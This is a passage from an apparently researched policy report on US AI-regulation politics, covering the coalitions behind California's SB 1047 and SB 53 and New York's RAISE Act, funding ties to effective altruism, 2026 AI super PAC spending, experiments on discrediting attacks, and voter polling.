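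Voice actors made a similar connection. In a letter of 19 September 2024 posted by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024), a group of organizations asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which makes AI developers describe their training data. People whose recorded voices may be in that data have a clear interest in AB 2013, and they lost nothing by supporting SB 1047 in the same letter.

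Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 and blamed effective altruists for drafting it, did not think the actors who supported it shared the movement's beliefs. After the veto, he wrote that Encode had recruited more than a hundred SAG-AFTRA members who knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some of them dismissed it. He said they supported the bill because they disliked AI and would have supported anything that hurt it. The actors themselves wrote that the bill was about protecting everyone, not just artists. If Ball is right, "effective altruist" is the wrong name for them. His description instead supports the complaint that some of the bill's supporters cared little about what was in it.

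Unions could more easily make the case for SB 53 because it included benefits for workers. The bill protected certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. It also set up a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and reserved three seats for labor organizations whose members AI affects. The California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and the ironworkers all registered support. The University of California, another supporter, stood to host the cluster. The Latino Community Foundation had given a similar reason for supporting SB 1047. It wanted Latino-led nonprofits and small businesses to have access to AI tools, and feared that a few powerful corporations would keep the benefits for themselves.

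The bills that unions sponsor are a better guide to their priorities than the other bills they support. In 2025 the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire people. Newsom vetoed it. The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, which would protect medical records that people share with health chatbots and preserve nurses' and doctors' right to use their own judgment when software recommends a treatment. In a hearing record published by CalMatters, Dolores Trujillo, a nurse in a newborn intensive care unit, testified for the bill alongside a representative of TechEquity. TechEquity's lobbying arm also supported SB 53, so the nurses had an ally in common with the AI safety groups. But the case for AB 1979 does not depend on frontier models posing a catastrophic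 risk.

### Sacks's claim about job losses

In June 2025 David Sacks claimed that warnings of job loss from AI served an influence operation by effective altruist billionaires. The claim extended the label to one of organized labor's oldest concerns. Dario Amodei, who does have connections to the movement, had made this easier to claim by predicting heavy job losses a few weeks earlier.

Worry about jobs doesn't depend on the billionaires' money or messages, as the claim requires. Unions had fought over new machines for generations before anyone founded an effective altruist charity. When actors went on strike in 2023, two years before Amodei's warning, they already worried that studios might use digital replicas to avoid paying them for a day's work.

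Sacks would have had a better case if he had waited until that October, when jobs were the top-scoring theme in the Seismic Foundation's message test. That result gave safety campaigners a tactical reason to talk about jobs. But they were taking up other people's worry, and its high score suggests that many people already had it.

The claim also leaves out legislators who came to the issue out of concern about employment. In a message about the moratorium, the New York State Senate listed the state bills at risk. One would require certain businesses to assess how their use of AI affects their workforce. Another would deny "qualified film" status to productions that use AI or self-driving vehicles in ways that displace employees. The list also included the RAISE Act. Five state senators and more than 50 other New York legislators had signed a letter against the moratorium, and their reasons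 evidently went well beyond frontier models.

Direct attacks on unions as effective altruists are hard to find. The statements by Tan, Sacks and Shyam Sankar did not single out SEIU, SAG-AFTRA or the teachers. In 2024 Ball warned safety advocates against an "unholy alliance" with unions, which implies that he saw the two as separate movements. The label covered unions only by implication, when someone attributed all support for AI regulation, or all talk of job loss, to effective altruism.

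Opponents of regulation may have left unions out because the label would do them little damage. Effective altruism has few members and an odd reputation, while a legislator in Sacramento may have hundreds of SEIU members in the district. People who know a home-care worker or a janitor would find it absurd to call the union a front for a philosophy of charitable giving.

### New York's RAISE Act

Unlike California's bill analyses, New York's bill memos do not list supporters. The evidence of who supported the RAISE Act comes from separate letters and is much less complete, so no comparable count is possible.

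On 12 December 2025 a group of New York parents wrote to Governor Hochul in support of the act. Some had lost children, and they blamed chatbots and social media. The letter, published by Tech Oversight (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, described "an aggressive lobbying campaign" by some of the world's largest AI companies against basic safety requirements. The parents urged Hochul to sign the version the legislature had passed.

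The act's main provisions would not stop a chatbot from encouraging a teenager to harm himself, so a critic could say the campaign was using the parents' grief to pass a law about something else. The parents could answer, as Jennie DeSerio did in Utah, that protecting children also takes basic transparency rules.

The parents got most of what they asked for. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the final act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an enforcement office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developer fees. The announcement, which gives the sponsors' side of the story, says they overcame "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists".

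### Signing, organizing and paying

Signing a letter takes a few minutes, so a skeptic can accept every figure in the count above and still think that a small group of effective altruists did the real work, while the NAACP and the librarians of Reading only signed. The records of who led each campaign partly support this objection.

| Campaign | Who led or sponsored it | Who joined |
| --- | --- | --- |
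| SB 1047, 2024 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | 40 other registered supporters |
| First letter against the moratorium, May 2025 | Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | 77 groups in all |
| Petition against the moratorium, June 2025 | Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech, Public Citizen and others | More than 60,000 people, with ten more groups in support |
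| Second letter against the moratorium, June 2025 | Common Sense Media, Encode, Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed first | 130 other signatories |
| SB 53, 2025 | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | 51 other registered supporters |
| Letter for SB 53, September 2025 | Design It For Us and Encode signed first | Child-safety and other civic groups |

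Encode led or helped to lead five of the six coalitions. Its share of the work was much larger than its share of the signatures, and the same was true of AI safety groups in general. They were three of the 134 signatories on the second moratorium letter, but two of the four that signed at the top. The first few names are therefore a better guide to which organization held these coalitions together than all the rest.

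The leaders were still a mixed group. Common Sense Media (2025) led the May letter with Encode, the Young People's Alliance and Fairplay, a group that opposes marketing to children. The signatories wrote that they worked "on the frontline of the consequences" of AI without guardrails. They objected that the moratorium would block laws on sexualized AI companions, social media algorithms and whistleblowers. Common Sense Media had campaigned on children's media for two decades and could have organized the letter without Encode.

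The petition shows that the campaign could run with Encode in a smaller role. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) lists Encode only as one of ten groups that supported the petition. The organizers gave different reasons for taking part. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports was concerned about AI systems that mislead people in finance and health care. Alison Rice of Accountable Tech objected to products designed to exploit personal data. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation mentioned transparency rules, young people online and protections for artists. Of the five organizers named, only Carson's group works mainly on AI.

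SB 53 depended much more on the safety groups. Two of its three sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, were safety groups, and the bill covered catastrophic risks that they had been founded to prevent or had long campaigned about. The child-safety groups that joined them argued instead, in the letter published by Encode AI (2025), that the bill would provide "the basic protections that we failed to enact when social media was first released". The analogy is reasonable, but SB 53 has no rules about children. Without Encode, most of these groups would probably have worked on a bill such as AB 1064 in September instead.

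A group's support can decide whether a bill becomes law even if the group did none of the drafting. Legislators already knew that AI safety researchers were worried about AI, so they learned little from seeing one more alignment nonprofit on the list. From a labor federation's support, they learned that people with votes, volunteers and campaign money would remember what they did. This makes unions valuable partners, but it also lets them refuse requests, and an organizer who needs SEIU more than it needs the organizer is in a poor position to give it orders.

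Lobbying disclosures only partly show who did the persuading. California requires organizations that lobby to report each quarter how much they spent and which bills they worked on, but not how much they spent on each bill. Suppose a labor federation reports spending $200,000 in a quarter and lists 60 bills, while an AI safety group reports $50,000 and lists two. The safety group may well have spent more on the frontier-model bill. If both groups divided their money evenly, the safety group spent $25,000 on that bill and the federation spent about $3,300. But the federation could also have spent half its budget on the bill and filed the same report.

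## Funding records: how far effective altruist money reaches

Grant records are more useful than lobbying reports for testing the claim that effective altruists pay for AI regulation, because they list the donor, the recipient and usually the purpose. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. A grant from Coefficient is therefore about as clear a funding tie to effective altruism as a group can have.

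### What Coefficient Giving pays for

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations). Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

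These totals don't show how much went to policy or advocacy. Individual grants give some idea.

| Recipient | Its work | Grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution | Research on aligning AI systems | $160 million (2026) |
| Redwood Research | Research on controlling AI systems that may be working against their users | More than $70 million over two years (2026) |
| Epoch AI | Data and benchmarks on AI progress | $68 million over three years (2026) |
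| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | Research, fieldbuilding and advocacy | $12.5 million in four grants (2022–2023) |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Think tank on AI policy | $11.5 million over two years (2025) |
| SeedAI | AI policy nonprofit | $1.6 million (2025) |

Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists the think tank's grant, and a grant list from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, includes SeedAI's. The three research groups received about $298 million, nearly twelve times the $25.6 million the three groups working on policy received. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because Coefficient chose the research grants as examples of its most ambitious recent giving, while the CAIS grants date from years when it gave far less.

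Research and policy also overlap, since a congressional aide may use research to write a bill. Coefficient Giving has paid the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security to study how to protect the weights of AI models, the files that contain what a model has learned. It has also invited proposals for policy reports and legal analysis that work out the details of policy options.

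Critics often cite CAIS as an example. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022. Open Philanthropy gave another $4.03 million in 2023, along with $1.43 million for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes. Those three grants total $10.6 million, which is probably the basis for Transformer's figure of more than $10.5 million by early 2024. A fourth grant, of $1.87 million in October 2023, brings the total to $12.5 million. In 2026, The Dossier put the total at more than $12 million, which suggests that no large grant has followed.

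The fourth was an "exit grant", which Open Philanthropy (2023) expected to support CAIS for about one year. On that estimate, the money would last through the fight over SB 1047 but run out more than a year before CAIS lent money to Humans First. Most of it was general support, which a group can spend on researchers, rent or lobbying (within legal limits), so the grant pages don't show how much went to lobbying.

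Coefficient Giving also influences money that its grants database does not show. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it says it advises more than 20 individual donors on their own giving to AI safety. It explains that some conservative groups "may not be a good fit" for Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, and that right-of-center groups benefit from having recognizably right-of-center funders.

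A critic could read this as a plan to hide the source of the money. It is also ordinary advice, since Republicans will be more willing to listen to a conservative group with conservative donors. Either way, a group can truthfully deny receiving a grant from Coefficient even if a donor gave to it on Coefficient's recommendation.

### How the total reached $1 billion

David Sacks took his figure of $1 billion from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who arrived at it in stages. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she counted half a billion dollars that effective altruist organizations had spent since 2014 on reducing existential risk from AI. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest came from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She used the organizations' websites and public databases of donations, and left out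 grants for more immediate concerns such as privacy, fairness and jobs.

This first count is plausible. *Longtermist Funders*, part of the AI-assisted reference site Longterm Wiki, puts Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety at $336 million, about two-thirds of Weiss-Blatt's total.

The second stage is weaker. In a post on X, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that the $500 million total and another of $883 million both left out $665 million from the Future of Life Institute. Adding it brought the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, which she summed up as "over $1 Billion". More than half of the $1.1 billion comes from that one institute.

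The two figures also measure different things. The first half billion was money that funders had given out, while the $665 million was the value of cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin gave the institute in 2021. The institute could take decades to spend that gift, so adding the two figures doesn't give a total for spending.

Sacks also described the money as paying to turn the public against AI, when its purpose was to study or reduce a risk. Nobody has divided the total between research and persuasion, but a good deal of it clearly went to work that few voters have heard of. Coefficient's examples of its past grants include scholarships for doctoral students and a test of whether AI models can help with dangerous biology. If a fifth of the $1.1 billion had paid for persuasion, that would be $220 million over about ten years, a large sum for a small movement but far less than Sacks claimed.

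The $1 billion figure is now too low as an estimate of total funding for AI safety. Coefficient's commitments for 2024 to 2026 alone exceed $1.5 billion. Coefficient also estimated that donors gave $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies all donors together gave $450–750 million to AI safety in 2024. Critics could fairly use a larger number than Sacks did if they described it correctly.

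Weiss-Blatt's broader argument about the movement's money, in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, is that its leaders always cared most about existential risk and used global poverty to attract recruits. She quotes striking evidence, including a 2013 comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called existential risk "the actual plot" and valued the rest of effective altruism mainly for bringing people to it.

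For most of the movement's history, its main funder's spending did not suggest a secret plan to work on AI. AI safety received about 12% of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had given away by 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient expected to give away $2 billion in 2026, so AI safety may now account for about half of its giving. Weiss-Blatt's argument describes the movement's funding in 2026 better than it describes funding in the decade she wrote about, though donors may simply have reacted to rapid progress in AI.

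### The Future of Life Institute, Omidyar and Anthropic

The Future of Life Institute has ties to effective altruism. Tallinn co-founded it, and the Washington Examiner reports that Open Philanthropy has funded it. But its wealth came mainly from Buterin, so whether the $665 million is effective altruist money depends on whether he counts as an effective altruist. Weiss-Blatt thinks he does. In her earlier article, though, she said that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds. Both statements can't describe the same period, because Musk would have had to give about $6 billion for Buterin's gift to make up only a tenth of the total. Musk's money is also unlikely to be effective altruist money, since he has sided with critics of Humans First.

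The Omidyar Network is easier to separate from effective altruism, because its co-founder, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, is not one of the movement's donors. Its money did not tie Encode to the movement, unlike the support from the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn's fund.

Anthropic is the hardest case. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Moskovitz and Tallinn were among its early investors, and several of its leaders have personal connections to the movement. But investors, unlike donors, expect a return, and Anthropic now gives its own money to influence rules that will apply to it. Critics say it promotes regulation that would favor it over its rivals. Anthropic replies that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny. If the critics are right, its political giving is ordinary corporate lobbying, and calling it effective altruism makes it sound more high-minded than it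 is.

### Campaign money in 2026

In *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit Higher Ground Institute, Kate Gage divides AI politics into six factions. Three of them spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections:

- the Tech Right, investors and executives who want light regulation and one federal law in place of state laws;
- AI Safety, which wants binding rules for frontier labs because advanced AI could be catastrophic;
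- AI Populists, who think the main problem is who controls AI and want to make the industry's money toxic.

The other three factions had no political action committees (PACs) of their own in the fight. AI Ethics has influence but spent nothing on campaigns, MAGA Populists took part mainly as voters and candidates, and Pragmatists work on the text of bills. As Sankar and Michael used it, the effective altruist label would cover most of the five factions, though it fits many people in only one of them.

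Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Tech Right committees spent $27.9 million, and committees favoring regulation spent $44.4 million. The second figure combines the AI Safety and AI Populist groups, which got their money from very different sources.

| Network | Main sources of money | Tie to effective altruism |
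| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future (Tech Right) | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million | None known |
| Public First (AI Safety) | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm; Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers, to its PACs | Through Anthropic |
| Guardrails Alliance (AI Populists) | Employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors | Coalition at most |
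| Tomorrow Together (AI Populists) | Democratic donors | None known |

Some of the AI employees who gave to Guardrails Alliance may be effective altruists, but federal filings list only donors' employers, not their philosophies. The $44.4 million also includes dues from teachers' and professors' unions, which clearly have their own reasons to worry about AI in classrooms and universities, so the whole sum can't be counted as effective altruist money.

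Anthropic's $40 million also can't simply be counted as part of the $44.4 million, because it went to Public First Action, a nonprofit that can spend money on things other than elections. According to *The Influence Machine*, Anthropic stipulated that its first $20 million could not be used to influence federal elections, and at least $5.5 million that the nonprofit passed to super PACs came from undisclosed donors. The restriction matters less than it might seem, because if Anthropic pays for a group's policy advertisements, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

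### Checking the campaign figures

Gage took her totals from a tracker run by Transformer. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker draws all its data from the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and follows a selected set of committees. It counts independent expenditures, meaning money that groups spend for or against candidates without coordinating with a campaign. Readers can check her totals against other trackers built on public filings.

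*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) reports $26.3 million from Leading the Future's network by 22 June, plus $1.9 million from Meta. The sum, $28.2 million, is slightly more than Gage's industry total four and a half months later. Around the same time as the June count, Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending by technology companies, had a lower figure of $24.7 million for Leading the Future.

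The trackers evidently follow different rules, and Gage's industry total is probably a few million dollars too low. Her guide lists the network's spending on the South Carolina Senate race as $3.2 million according to FEC records, but $4.8 million according to the press. It also lists about $2 million in spending on three other Senate races by Alliance for a Better Future, a separate pro-industry group. Adding several million dollars to the industry's total would still leave the other side ahead.

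Who had more money depends on what is measured, though. Leading the Future claimed more than $140 million in contributions and commitments, according to *The Influence Machine*, while Citation Needed found that its three PACs had raised $75.8 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that its main PAC still held $31.5 million at the end of June, after moving $20 million to two affiliated PACs. Adding up all the payments in the filings counts that $20 million twice, once when the main PAC transfers it and again when an affiliate buys advertisements.

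None of these totals includes everything the two sides spent on persuasion. Public First Action and Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI can both pay for messages about policy without naming their donors. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported that Innovation Council Action announced a $100 million campaign in March, but that figure is planned spending, not actual spending.

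The committees favoring regulation took the lead in spending only in the second half of the year, which the final totals don't show. An early snapshot of Transformer's tracker had the industry side ahead by $8.15 million to $3.56 million. In late June, Public First's $18.9 million still trailed Leading the Future. By then the two sides had spent more than $15 million on a single Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores was running, according to WYSU (2026).

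That order fits Citation Needed's description of Public First as a response to Leading the Future. One donor to a safety PAC told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending and that the PAC backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz had "motivated me in particular". At least some of the money that critics attribute to effective altruism was therefore given in response to spending by the critics' own side.

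### Did the money create the support or follow it?

Coefficient provides some of the best evidence that money built the AI safety movement. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger wrote that it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" starting in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. He told Smith that organizations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Funders like to take credit, but the record supports them here. Weiss-Blatt calculated that Open Philanthropy had supplied more than 90% of CAIS's funds by the end of 2023. Coefficient also says that part of its job is helping to create organizations that should exist but don't.

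Donors with that much money can choose a field's priorities without giving anyone orders. If they fund work on engineered pandemics but not on biased hiring software, more people will work on pandemics. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that safety advocacy in Washington consists of a few organizations dominated by a narrow set of ideas about tactics. He thinks funding that is too narrow and too visible invites suspicion, and the history of the effective altruist label supports his view.

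The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German organization that promotes liberal politics, goes much further, saying that the discussion of existential risk "did not arise organically" and offering SB 1047 as perhaps the best example of what the money achieved. The claim is partly right about SB 1047, since a grantee's advocacy arm helped write the bill. It fits the coalition against the state-law moratorium much less well, because most of its members had causes of their own and no known funding from the movement.

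Money can also follow support that already exists. Coefficient says that progress in AI has increased the "political appetite" for advocacy, which has led to promising new initiatives it can fund. A donor who sees parents and unions already demanding rules may pay for a lobbyist to help them. The grant then makes the campaign more visible and perhaps more successful, but it isn't why people joined.

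A list of grants doesn't show whether a donor changed a group's work or funded what the group was already doing. An investigator would also need to know what each group did before its first grant and after its last one. For Encode, the investigator would compare the bills it worked on while Omidyar was its main funder with those it took up after receiving money from the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn. If the kind of bill changed just after a grant, Encode's proposal to the donor would help show who had suggested the change.

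What happens to a group after its funding stops is also informative, but the two cases here are ambiguous. CAIS lasted at least two years beyond its exit grant and started Humans First, so it either found other donors or had saved enough to continue. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strict rules, largely shut down in 2025 when it couldn't raise enough money. A group may survive because it has broad support or because one rich donor replaced another, and it may close because nobody wanted it or because its managers made mistakes.

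The most useful record would be Coefficient's list of rejected applicants. Coefficient says it turns down many proposals, including good ones, so some advocacy groups must have narrowly missed a grant that similar groups received. Suppose 20 groups just above the cutoff got money and 20 just below it did not, and two years later 18 of the funded groups were still campaigning for AI rules. If 16 of the rejected groups were too, the grants mostly went to groups that would have campaigned anyway. If only three were, the grants were keeping the campaigns going. Tax filings and the groups' websites would show which groups had survived, but only Coefficient knows which ones it nearly funded.

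## Experiments, polls and votes: what the label achieved

Tracing a grant to an AI safety group hurts a bill only if hearing about the grant makes people think worse of the bill. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the effective altruist label has that effect. The nearest experiments tested similar attacks, such as telling people that a scientist has a conflict of interest or that a citizens' group is a front. Polls, votes and elections are more directly relevant, but so much else was happening at the time that the label's effect is hard to isolate.

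### Attacks on scientists and front groups

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on research with attacks on the person who did it. The participants were 439 American college students in the first run of the experiment and 199 adults from 39 states in the second. Each participant read 24 short claims, 12 of which were included only to disguise the purpose of the study. Of the other 12, six stood alone and six each came with a different kind of attack. Participants then rated each claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose).

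The researchers chose obscure or invented claims so that nobody would already have a firm opinion. In one example, a Dr. Martinez claims that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. They measured the effect of each attack by comparing ratings of a claim with and without the attack. The table gives the results as Cohen's d, which divides the average change by how widely the changes varied. A value around 0.5 counts as a medium effect.

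| Attack | What participants read about Dr. Martinez | Effect on students | Effect on adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed research | His study had no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Fraud in this research | He made up some of the foot powder data | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Fraud in earlier research | He made up data for an earlier paper | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.41 | 0.58 |
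| Poor education | His university had very low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Sloppiness | Many researchers in his field thought him sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

A conflict of interest did about as much damage as a real flaw in the research, although it doesn't show whether the powder works. The differences among the first four attacks were not statistically significant. The two attacks on the scientist's competence had no detectable effect.

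David Sacks's talk of "propaganda money" was close to a conflict-of-interest charge, and the experiment gives some reason to think such charges work on people who know little about a bill. The effect of Shyam Sankar's line about shrimp welfare is harder to guess. The line questions people's judgment more than their honesty, and attacks on ability failed in both samples, but Barnes and colleagues did not test ridicule.

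The effect on a bill would probably be smaller than the effect on Dr. Martinez. Participants had only his word for the claim, but a bill has a public text and usually many supporters. The company that paid him also stood to profit from what he said. Most donors to AI safety groups would not make money from SB 53, though Anthropic's position is closer to that company's.

Accusing Dr. Martinez of faking the foot powder data did no more harm than pointing out a flaw in the study, even though the accusation attacked both him and his research. If political attacks work the same way, the label would add little for people who have already heard a good objection to a bill, and would help opponents most with people who have heard no other objection.

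Critics of Humans First made a different charge, that it was an astroturf group. Lock and Seele (2017), in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*, tested a charge of this kind on business students at a German university. The students read about a campaign against a referendum on executive pay. One version was based on a real Swiss case in which an agency sought students to open fake email accounts and pose online as critical citizens. In the other, a pro-business student association allied with the business lobby.

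After the researchers removed unreliable answers, 82 remained. On a seven-point scale, students gave the astroturf campaign 2.82 for trust and the grassroots one 3.58, a large difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. They also rated the astroturf campaign less authentic, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. Even the grassroots campaign scored below the middle of the trust scale.

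Lock and Seele did not ask how the students would vote, so their study does not show whether people who lose trust in a campaign also stop supporting its cause. The fake campaign was also much worse than anything critics have shown Humans First did, and Humans First's activists appeared under their own names.

Exposing one front group can also harm other advocacy groups. *Poisoning the Well* describes two survey experiments in which participants learned that a local advocacy group was secretly working for a corporation or, in the second experiment, a think tank. In both, trust in advocacy groups in general fell significantly. An exposé of Humans First might therefore make people warier of a parents' group that never had a sponsor. Reports that marketers paid influencers to attack "AI doomers" presumably lower trust in advocacy too, so the effect would not help only one side.

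### What a test of the label would need

A test of the label would have to separate the effect of naming a bill's supporters from the effect of their arguments. *How interest groups influence public opinion* illustrates the difference with Greenpeace. Someone who hears that Greenpeace opposes a policy may infer that the policy harms the environment, without hearing any argument. Some earlier studies found that learning a group's position changed people's opinions, but they did not separate the effect of the name from that of the argument. The article concludes in its subtitle that "arguments matter more than the sources". A name like Greenpeace also works as a shortcut only because many people recognize it.

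Rethink Priorities, a research organization whose staff also survey the effective altruism movement's members, has come closest to testing the label's effect. It asked the public about different ways of presenting effective altruism and related ideas. Longtermism was consistently less popular than the other terms, and people generally liked specific causes, such as AI safety and pandemic preparedness, better than broader concepts. These results give opponents of a safety bill a reason to talk about the philosophy behind it. But the researchers tested names a movement might choose for itself, not labels used as accusations.

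Researchers could test directly whether the label reduces support by giving a summary of the RAISE Act to four groups chosen at random. The first would read only the summary, and the second would also read that critics say effective altruists wrote the act. The third would read the same accusation with an explanation of effective altruism. The fourth would read an objection to the act itself, such as its cost to developers. The researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 60% to 55%. Campaigns that spend tens of millions of dollars could easily afford this, and some may have done it privately.

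### Who has heard of effective altruism

The third group would need an explanation because very few Americans know what effective altruism is. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025, and 12% said they had heard of it. But 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. When asked to explain effective altruism, only 1–2% mentioned anything close to its main ideas, and fewer than 1% did so clearly.

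The previous survey, *Pulse 2024*, had nearly the same results. It ran from July to September 2024, during the last months of the fight over SB 1047. At least 98% of American adults would not have known what Garry Tan meant when he wrote "EA just doing EA things". His remark could still influence people in the technology industry, who were probably his intended readers.

More people knew of the movement's biggest scandal than of the movement itself. In 2025, 16% said they had heard of FTX and 20% of Sam Bankman-Fried, compared with 4% for Open Philanthropy. Of those who could explain effective altruism, 65–70% had a positive view of it and 20–28% a negative one, depending on how strictly the researchers judged the explanations. People who had heard of FTX rated the movement lower.

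Rethink Priorities also read a short description of effective altruism to people who had not heard of it. The description emphasized evidence and cost-effective charities and mentioned AI as one of several long-term risks. Of these people, 57% had a positive impression and 7% a negative one. A critic would have described the movement differently, but the result suggests that its name is hard to use as an insult. Most voters need to be told what effective altruism is before they can dislike it, and both words in the name sound like praise.

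The survey came months before Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" and more than a year before the Defense Department's slogan. Awareness may have risen a good deal since then, and opinions may have changed. Favorable reactions to the description had already fallen slightly since 2024, with one of the largest drops among Republicans, so the label would not necessarily be the cause of a further fall.

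### What voters want, by party

Amy Kremer of Humans First often cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted regulatory guardrails on AI. Transformer repeats the figures without giving the wording of the question, which matters because few people would say they oppose "guardrails". Both the institute and Kremer favor regulation, so the figures are worth comparing with other polls.

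Transformer also cites a 2025 poll by the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI. Pew asked people whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The parties again hardly differed, although they were much more divided over effective altruism.

| Share who | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted guardrails on AI (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 77% |
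| Were more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 51% | 50% |
| Liked effective altruism when they read a description of it (Rethink Priorities) | 67% | 50% |
| Disliked it | 4% | 10% |

The gap between the parties is 5 percentage points on guardrails and 17 on liking effective altruism. This may help explain why Republican opponents of regulation would rather talk about the movement. Most of their own voters disagree with them about rules for AI, and they have more room to persuade those voters about effective altruism, though only one Republican in ten disliked the movement as described.

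A more detailed poll, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents had to choose between policies. Required government review of the most capable models beat voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states regulate it until Congress passed its own rules and 20% would let them do so indefinitely.

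Answers to such questions depend heavily on the options offered. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% supported a ban on local data centers, but only 38% did when it offered safety standards as an alternative. Preferring required review to voluntary review also doesn't mean that a voter supports SB 53, with its particular thresholds and deadlines.

Pollsters with other interests got similar results. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative group that had campaigned against the moratorium, surveyed voters three times in 2025 and found what it called "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to blocking state AI laws. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a March 2026 poll with no advocacy group behind it, found that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and that seven in ten thought it would reduce the number of jobs. A poll's sponsor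 may explain a few points' difference in support for regulation, but probably not the majority.

Answers about extinction vary more. In the September 2026 Politico poll cited by Nolan and Forlini, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters three months earlier, only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Both results can be right, because someone who puts the chance at one in ten might call the risk moderate without thinking extinction likely.

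Nolan and Forlini add that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism. One poll can't establish that, because the same question would have to be asked before and after the attacks began. Even then, the growth might have other causes, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings from Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, which came in the same weeks as the attacks.

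Jain also found that only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, nearly all ranked other issues higher. A politician who opposed a popular AI bill in June 2026 could therefore expect to lose few votes over it.

### What happened to the bills

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, about two months after Tan's remark. Neither his veto message nor Senator Wiener's response mentioned effective altruism. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it held large models to strict standards even when they did basic tasks. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener complained that by Newsom's account the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

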